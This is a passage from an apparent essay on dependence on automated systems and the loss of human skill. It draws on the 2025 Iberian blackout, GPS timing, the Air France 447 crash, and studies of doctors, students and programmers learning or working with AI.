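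pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* relates that the panel credited prepared procedures and fallback strategies for the speed of recovery. The most useful fallback was a neighbour whose grid still worked. The black-start plants did less well. Several that had a legal duty to start alone could not do so stably, and attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and elsewhere, so those regions had to wait for power from next door. Some of the black-start plants were fallbacks only on paper.

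Communication problems caused further delay. Remote controls failed at some substations, so companies had to send crews to operate them by hand, and the crews had trouble reaching their control centres because the telephone networks had lost power. Restoring the power therefore depended on telephones that needed power themselves, which is much the same problem that Forster's Mending Apparatus had.

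The outage was also short, lasting sixteen hours on a mild, sunny April day, so we can infer little from it about a week-long blackout in January. Spain keeps at least 92 days' worth of oil products in reserve, but CNMC warns that a longer blackout might have kept that fuel from reaching anyone, because some depots and filling stations have only small generators and others have none.

### Time from satellites

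Satellite navigation is another machine of this kind, and most of its users don't know that they use it. The American GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts supply time as well as position.

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and since light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second, a tiny error would ruin the result. But the error is the same for every satellite:

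measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. It can then correct its clock to well within a millionth of a second. A receiver fixed to a roof can serve purely as a very accurate clock.

Many mobile phone networks use satellite time to synchronise neighbouring masts, because masts that share a frequency interfere with one another if they transmit at the wrong moment. Banks and exchanges use it to record the order of trades. Grid operators use it to compare measurements taken at the same instant hundreds of kilometres apart, which lets them detect swings like those of 28 April. The panel wants more of the instruments that take these measurements, so making the grid sturdier may also make it more dependent on satellites.

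A London taxi driver can cross the city without satnav, but people cannot keep time to the microsecond without a clock. Satellite timing is a capable machine in the strict sense, and only other clocks can replace it.

### What an outage would cost, and what governments are building

In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated for the American standards agency NIST that losing GPS for thirty days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and more if it happened during planting season. RTI worked sector by sector, asking specialists what they would use instead and adding up the difference. In a similar study for the British government, published in 2023, the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing all satellite navigation would cost Britain about £1.4 billion for one day and £7.6 billion for a week.

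The British figure per day is at least as large as the American one, although the American economy is more than seven times the size. The two studies must be counting different things, so neither number is very reliable beyond its order of magnitude. Both also depend on guesses about how people would cope, which nobody has been able to check against a real national outage.

The main ground-based alternative to satellite timing is eLoran, a modern version of a wartime radio navigation system. Its transmitters send powerful low-frequency signals that are much harder to jam than faint satellite signals. The United States shut down its older Loran stations in 2010 because GPS seemed to have made them unnecessary. The authorities in Forster's story abolished respirators for the same reason. China and South Korea have since built eLoran transmitters. Britain is funding eLoran and a National Timing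 Centre, a set of atomic clocks at separate sites that can distribute time without satellites.

For electricity, the panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training for grid companies and power stations, and 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks. In March 2026, Spain still had only a draft decree requiring phone companies to keep essential equipment running through a power cut. CNMC supports the decree but points out that a target based on share of population could leave rural areas without coverage, and these areas lose power more often. It also wants phone companies to carry one another's customers in an emergency, which Sweden took more than two years to prepare. It considers backup power for the whole railway unrealistic. Since some services won't get a second supply, somebody has to decide which ones are worth it.

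### Why people accept this, and when they shouldn't

Few people worry about depending on the electricity grid, and they have decent reasons not to. Specialists understand its parts, faults are obvious at once because the lights go out, and repair crews get regular practice. By the end of Forster's story, the Machine has none of these advantages.

Before the 2025 blackout, engineers knew how transformers, solar farms and protective switches worked, but nobody had foreseen that they would interact in this way, and grid operators could not see most of the rooftop panels. Afterwards, unlike Forster's operators, people worked out how the parts had interacted. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigating panel met sixteen times in ten months. Even then, companies were reluctant to share what they knew. When the Spanish government's committee asked 67 companies and other bodies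 for permission to publish their data, only one gave it outright.

The weaknesses behind a blackout may not be obvious. Wrong settings on a protective switch, for example, do no harm until the voltage rises. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, a voltage surge disconnected large industrial users in Spain. The ministry asked the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for an explanation and received it shortly before eleven on the morning of 28 April, about an hour and a half before the blackout. Red Eléctrica says that nobody can link the two events, and they did differ in several ways. But in both, the voltage rose and generators disconnected, so the first was at least a warning that the margins were thin.

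Faults in satellite timing can go unnoticed for longer. A good receiver that loses its signal switches to its own clock, which drifts slowly, so the network it serves may fail hours later and somewhere else. A false signal is worse, because the receiver shows a plausible but wrong time.

Repair crews practise on common faults, such as a fallen line or a burnt-out transformer, while the rest of the grid is working. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas university in Madrid, note that the worst earlier incidents on the Iberian peninsula, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, never brought down the whole system. Nobody on duty in 2025 had restarted it after a total shutdown, except in exercises.

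Skill matters here, but only the skill of a few thousand people. When the remote controls failed, the companies still had staff who could drive to a substation and work the switches by hand. If the companies had relied so fully on remote control that they no longer employed such people, the table above would have been much longer. The panel's proposal for regular tests and joint training would help preserve that skill, but its recommendations are voluntary.

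## Airline autopilots and the pilots who must take over

The engineers who restarted Spain's grid after the blackout in April 2025 had only done it before in exercises, but they had most of a day. An airline pilot may have less than a minute to respond when the autopilot switches itself off. An autopilot holds the height, course and speed that the crew have set, and has no judgement of its own. If it loses the measurements it needs, it disconnects, and pilots who may have flown very little by hand that month have to take over.

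### Why automation leaves people the hardest part

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement is likely to go wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms but took some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable try to remove them by automating everything they can. The operators are left with the remaining tasks, including emergencies, even though the designers didn't trust them with routine work.

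The operators then lose the practice that emergencies require. An experienced operator who changes a setting makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing back and forth. This timing deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner again. He also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. Since he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he must do a task that needs more skill than usual after his own skills have weakened.

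Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do that.

Operators have to monitor the machine, which people do badly. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also points out that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions.

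She recommends some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as set responses. With better automation, people step in less often and may need more training, which companies that automated to save on labour may be reluctant to provide.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and collected no data of her own. Her argument probably applies more strongly to aircraft than to many of the industrial plants she had in mind, because a pilot can't shut everything down while working out what to do.

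### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the report of the official French investigation, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, small external tubes used to measure airspeed. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32, and the other, aged 37, had more than twice his flying hours.

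When the speed measurements stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls the engines. The flight computers also switched from "normal law", in which they prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

The aircraft was otherwise sound and still tended to hold level flight by itself. The crew needed only to make gentle corrections, mostly to keep the wings level, while setting a sensible nose angle and engine power and finding the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

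The younger copilot took the controls and moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop to correct a roll, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also pulled back on the stick, and the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, read out warning messages in no clear order and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It went on for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The younger copilot applied full power and kept pulling back.

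When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

### Did the crew lose a skill?

People often cite this accident as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. The rocking wings do fit Bainbridge's description of an operator out of practice, and long-haul crews get few chances to practise. In the previous six months, the younger copilot had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings. An internal Air France safety report found that long-haul pilots, or pilots trained from scratch for airline work, sometimes had poor flying skills.

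But BEA puts more weight on the copilots' lack of training for this situation. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and already knew how to respond. At cruising height, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but without the stream of messages that came with the real failure. So they had mostly never learned the skill they needed, and refreshing their earlier training would not have taught it to them.

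The displays also misled the crew. The computers had detected the conflicting speed readings but displayed no message about them. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the pilots could have thought the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared, and at one point indicated a climb. BEA thinks the younger copilot probably tried to follow it. If so, this was an understandable case of over-reliance.

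Later the stall warning became confusing, because it cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the younger copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

Being startled can explain the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick, but the BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. It suggests that he may have been preoccupied with the roll or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

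Crews on earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings in cruise didn't apply the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all those who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. Yet those flights stayed close to their intended paths. Poor displays and poor training therefore can't be the whole explanation for the accident, since the earlier crews presumably had much the same. Air France 447 differed in its long climb, which better basic handling might have prevented. But BEA doesn't compare the copilots' manual flying with how well they flew by hand earlier in their careers, which would be needed to show that they had lost this skill.

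### What pilots forget and what they keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew into Memphis, most for the first time, with a copilot who carried out routine requests but had instructions not to offer advice.

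The pilots flew first with the autopilot and then by hand, sometimes following the flight director and sometimes using only the basic instruments. They handled the controls and read the instruments well. On the approach to the runway, no pilot flying by hand strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

The clearest weakness was speed control during a missed approach, the climb a crew makes when it can't land. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the worse result under flying without the flight director, but its text seems to reverse the two conditions.

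Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this but no longer practised it. The experimenters also made three instruments fail without telling the pilots, and switched off the system that would have warned them.

| Task | Pilots who erred, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 |
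| Staying above the minimum height on the approach | 3 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Flying the published heading after a missed approach | 6 |
| Finding the point where the missed approach begins | 7 |
| Holding course with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Holding height with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. Most could work the equipment but lost track of where they were or what came next. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

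The false airspeed readings came from a simulated blockage of the probes, much like the one on Air France 447. All the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was. But 15 also let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the warning, one of them 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should have, though only five added power.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they follow the flight closely while the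 machine flies it. That is plausible, but it may instead be that weaker pilots daydream more, and with only 16 pilots it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on only one occasion, so they could not measure loss directly either. A 1971 experiment did so by training pilots until they were proficient, stopping them from flying for four months and then testing them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that pilots lose the mental skills of flying before the manual ones.

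However, the pilots in both studies had first learned to fly well by hand. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never have those skills. Casner and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce basic training.

### What the figure of 38 per cent measures

The claim, often repeated by writers on automation, that 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness comes from a study of 16 pilots. The figure appears in three different results, as either six pilots out of 16 or 12 speed targets out of 32. Writers probably mean the result for the heading after a missed approach, because they often pair it with 44 per cent, the share of pilots who got the missed approach point wrong. If so, six pilots, on one occasion each, flew more than 10 degrees off a heading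 printed on their chart. Even if these volunteers were typical, the true share among such pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent.

The figure is the share of pilots who made an error, and it doesn't measure how much ability any of them had lost. Park and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a 38 per cent fall in capability in their mathematical model, reasoning that the pilots had once mastered these tasks. The same reasoning would give a fall of 94 per cent for the stall warnings and 6 per cent for the beacon tuning.

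### Getting the practice back

Regulators began to act on manual flying in 2013. In January the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to promote flying by hand when conditions allow, and its European counterpart issued similar advice that spring. In November the FAA issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. BEA had asked European regulators for similar training, including regular practice with stalls at high altitude. The FAA published fuller guidance on manual flying in 2022, but it was advisory and did not require airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

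Flying by hand on ordinary flights and training in a simulator maintain different skills. Pilots fly by hand mostly after take-off and before landing. At cruising height, where airliners may pass only a thousand feet above one another, the rules normally call for an automatic system to hold the altitude. More hand flying near airports would therefore not have given the Air France copilots the practice they lacked. If Casner and colleagues are right, it would also do little to maintain the skills that fade fastest, unless pilots switched off the navigation computer as well.

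Simulator training can cover high-altitude flight, but crews usually know roughly what is coming. The BEA doubts that such exercises prepare crews to be startled, and says trainers can't reproduce every combination of messages an airspeed failure might trigger.

There is little evidence on whether practice works, and it is discouraging. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have practised only a few familiar faults. A comparison this small could also easily miss a real benefit.

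It is also hard to know whether the official advice has changed what pilots do. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Accidents like Air France 447 are so rare that even a very effective rule might take decades to show up in accident figures.

### Is the loss worth accepting?

Airlines can reasonably reply that flying became far safer while pilots were doing less of it by hand. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced a risk of death of about one in 13.7 million per boarding in 2018–2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. This roughly fortyfold improvement already includes any deaths that lost skill may have caused, so modern aviation as a whole is clearly a better choice than 1970s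 aviation.

Automation probably deserves a substantial part of the credit for safer flying, though not all of it, because engines, weather radar, warnings of high ground and accident investigation also improved. Airbus's own statistics show fewer fatal losses of control per flight in aircraft whose computers limit what the pilot can do than in the previous generation. Air France Flight 447 used one of these aircraft, and it crashed after that protection had switched off.

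But accident rates don't show that losing the skill is harmless. They don't count the accidents that pilots prevent, as on the earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings and carried on. Many of the pilots behind the good record also trained on less automated aircraft, so it may be a poor guide to how well their successors will cope.

Airlines can have both autopilots and skilled pilots if they pay for more hours in the simulator. Nobody has good figures for how many extra hours would be worth the money. Practice on passenger flights costs less but carries some risk. Casner's pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets on the way into Memphis with the autopilot on and 11 of 48 when they flew by hand with the flight director, although the difference could be due to chance.

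Engineers can also reduce the need for the skill. Some newer airliners can estimate their speed from other sensors if the probes fail, which would have helped the crew of Air France 447 a great deal. Bainbridge thought that a machine must handle any emergency that happens too fast for people to respond. But with each such improvement, pilots take over less often, so they will have even less practice when they face the remaining failures, which will tend to be ones nobody anticipated.

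## Doctors, students and programmers who work with AI

Airline pilots have flown with autopilots for decades, but most doctors, students and programmers have worked with AI for only a few years. Few studies have followed them for more than three months, and many tested them within an hour. The AI in these studies also does more of the thinking than an autopilot. It points out a suspicious spot in a patient's bowel, solves an equation or writes a program.

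Deskilling means losing a skill, but writers on AI tend to use the word for every bad result of working with AI, even when people never had the skill. If teenagers who use AI fail to learn algebra, it doesn't follow that surgeons who use it will forget how to operate. People may also overestimate how well they would manage without AI, and those who don't notice that they have lost a skill are unlikely to do anything about it.

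### Doctors who look for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the patient's large bowel, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates mean fewer cancers later.

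In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), a relative fall of about 21 per cent.

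If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed a growth in about one in every 17 of the later patients that they would have found a few months earlier. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the patients, the season or something else about the clinics may have changed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but they could not adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

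Lack of practice also seems an unlikely cause, because the doctors still averaged about 34 examinations each without AI in the later three months, compared with 42 before. A change of habit seems more likely than a lost skill. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people's eyes move less over the screen when AI marks it for them, and doctors who are used to waiting for those marks may search less thoroughly even when working without AI.

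The review found no other direct evidence, but it overlooks a Norwegian trial that appeared in June 2026 and suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

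| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically reliable. AI helped the newer doctors while they had it, and average performance was not clearly better or worse after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, three did better in the last phase than in the first and three did worse.

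The Polish and Norwegian studies both express the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12 for the Norwegian figure. A fall as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in the experienced Norwegian group, but a smaller one remains possible. However, the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian doctors judged the size of each polyp themselves.

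The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but wear off once the AI is gone, which fits the idea of a changed habit. A temporary effect would be less worrying for the profession as a whole than for a hospital whose AI system suddenly fails, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

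There are other reasons to doubt that the Norwegian result shows doctors keep their skills after using AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and if they mostly ignored it, taking it away would have made little difference. The newer doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, but doctors may improve over that time for many reasons.

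Bainbridge worried about later operators who never had the manual skill. That worry would apply to doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from their first patient, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study included any. Even the newer Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### Students who practise with the answers to hand

Studies of students are a better test of whether people learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey, held over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with plain GPT-4 (the model then behind ChatGPT), some with a version called GPT Tutor, and some without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

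| Compared with students who never had AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Loss largely removed |

Both versions used GPT-4. The plain version would solve a problem for anyone who asked, and Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints designed by teachers and withhold the solution, so students still had to do some of the work. Its users probably also did better during practice because the teachers' hints helped the model avoid mistakes that plain GPT-4 could make.

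GPT Tutor, often seen as the success of this experiment, avoided most of the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice grades but made no comparable gain in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both kinds of AI were helping students greatly.

These students failed to learn something their classmates learned, rather than losing knowledge they already had. The experiment doesn't show whether they caught up later in the year.

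A shorter study found that AI can also affect whether people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some people had an AI assistant for the first 11 or 12 problems. The assistant had the solutions in advance, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". It was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone.

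In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who were very bad at fractions could solve three if they had AI. The second experiment fixed this by testing people beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping (10 per cent against 7) was small enough to be chance.

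The smaller gap is more credible, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made anyone forget fractions. The people without AI were warmed up because they had just done 11 problems by themselves. The others had missed that practice, and some may have resented losing their helper. Nobody's pay depended on the answers, so people had little reason to keep trying when a problem was hard. The researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the difference would last until the next day.

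Scores varied more with how people used the assistant than with whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted only the answers may have cared less about the task.

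### When AI helps people learn

The most careful result on the other side comes from Middlebury College in Vermont. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, taken without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

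About a week later the students took another test, this time unannounced. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, though a gap that large could arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Their new essays, also written without AI, were somewhat better too. Some of the first-day gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding the rule-breakers cut that gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody appears to have cheated a week later.

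Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. So AI has helped learning more often than it has hurt it, at least in experiments. But much of this research tests AI tutors adapted for teaching, whereas students at home mostly use ordinary chatbots.

The Middlebury students gained when the Turkish ones lost because they used AI differently. Among those who used it, 61 per cent used it only as a tutor, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9 per cent used it solely to do the work for them. The students in that 9 per cent handed in excellent essays on the first day, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than anyone else's. The group is far too small to support any further conclusions.

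The material differed as well. A student can learn what carbon capture is by reading a good explanation, but learning to solve equations takes practice. The Middlebury students could also earn lottery tickets for correct answers, which gave them some reason to learn the material rather than just finish the task.

The time students spend working may matter most. At Middlebury, both groups spent about the same amount of time, and most students used the full 35 minutes. Those with AI spent a little less time writing and a little more reading. At home, a student who finishes early can stop working. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines records of mathematics problems that students worked on before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, unsupervised students got through word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, faster than before. They then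 did worse on problems of that kind in supervised tests.

Records like these can't rule out the effects of other changes in schools after 2022, so the drop is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. But a study of Chinese secondary pupils, which Contractor and Reyes cite, found a similar pattern. The pupils who lost marks in exams were mostly those who used AI to rush through their homework. AI users who spent as long on it as everyone else scored as well as pupils who didn't use AI.

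### Programmers who learn a new tool

Programmers have to keep learning because their tools change. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when programmers learn a new tool with an AI assistant. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One had to print a message every second while other parts of the program kept running.

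Half of the programmers had a chat assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI, in which they explained how Trio works, read code and found mistakes. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, though it works out at about 15 per cent. The AI group wasn't reliably faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in one case.

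The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors as they worked, and those with AI ran into one. Some of these errors were specific to Trio, and people could get past them only by working out how the library handles its tasks, so programmers who avoided the errors by using AI missed that chance to learn.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

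| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
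| Had AI find and fix the errors, over and over | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups in the top half of the table learned about as much as the programmers without AI, but not clearly more. The scores imply that the AI users averaged about 51 per cent, which would put the programmers without AI at about 66. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those without AI, in about the same time. The four who left everything to the assistant saved three or four minutes and learned much less.

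The table is weak evidence for how programmers should use an AI assistant. The best score comes from only two people. Programmers who ask follow-up questions may be curious people who would have learned Trio well from a printed manual too. Retyping the assistant's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, so any benefit probably comes from thinking about the code.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The study therefore tested how well skilled people learned something new, and it lasted about an hour. Nobody checked what they remembered the following week, or whether those who needed Trio for their jobs would soon have learned it anyway.

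In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave first-year students in Sydney three exercises in C, then tested what they remembered, both immediately and only two days later. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the exercises, and students with an ordinary web search scored 69 per cent. Among the 55 students included in the analysis, those who had used ChatGPT remembered less. They scored 41 per cent on the immediate memory test, compared with 53 per cent for the web search group, and 39 per cent on the later one, compared with 52 per cent.

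Many of the questions were about details of the code that students had handed in, and people unsurprisingly remember less of what they didn't write. The AI group also forgot no faster than the other group, but had learned less to begin with. An earlier trial with Python beginners, which Bergh and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in what students retained, either immediately or a week later.

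Several of these studies rely on people not using AI when asked not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about a quarter. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could record people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help. Any cheating would probably have made their two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than they found.

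### Do people notice what they haven't learned?

Students in the Turkish experiment who used AI often didn't realize they had learned less, which makes the loss more serious. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that these students, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

The programmers were more realistic. Those with AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. The students in Sydney who had AI also knew that much of the work wasn't theirs, and claimed only 45 per cent of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81 per cent for students without AI.

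Students at Middlebury underestimated their scores on the second test, guessing that they had got about 37 per cent of the questions right when the true figure was 51. Students who hadn't been allowed to use the AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close.

Familiarity doesn't always correct people's misjudgments, though. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. It made them 19 per cent slower, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They misjudged their speed, not their skill, and the AI tools dated from early 2025, but these were professionals judging their own daily work.

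So people sometimes overrate themselves after using AI and sometimes don't. This may depend on what evidence they have of their ability. A student with a page of correct answers has some reason to feel confident, while a programmer who has just struggled through a quiz has reason to doubt themselves. If so, regular unaided tests would help people judge their ability, even if the tests taught them nothing. None of these studies tracked how people rated their own ability over months of use. Surveys of people who say they have become dependent on AI are a different kind of evidence, and fit better in a discussion of the decisions people hand over in daily life.

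### Help that leaves people some of the work

An obvious remedy, as with GPT Tutor, is to build AI that makes people do part of the task. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor and left others to use the same tool as they liked. The researchers used, for example, a fixed sequence of prompts, written advice or a requirement to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in three and by 0.78 in the fourth.

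These figures compare one way of using AI with another, so they don't show whether the steered students learned more than they would have without AI. In the Turkish experiment, steering did little more than undo the harm from unsteered use. In one of the two failures, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial that taught students to use AI better, run in a compulsory programming course at a large North American university. In week 8, each student received one of four kinds of short lesson. The lessons improved students' prompts by leading them to ask more for help with learning. To test whether the effects lasted, the final exam about six weeks later included a paper-and-pencil question that students answered without AI. Most trials in this field would be more convincing with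 a similar test.

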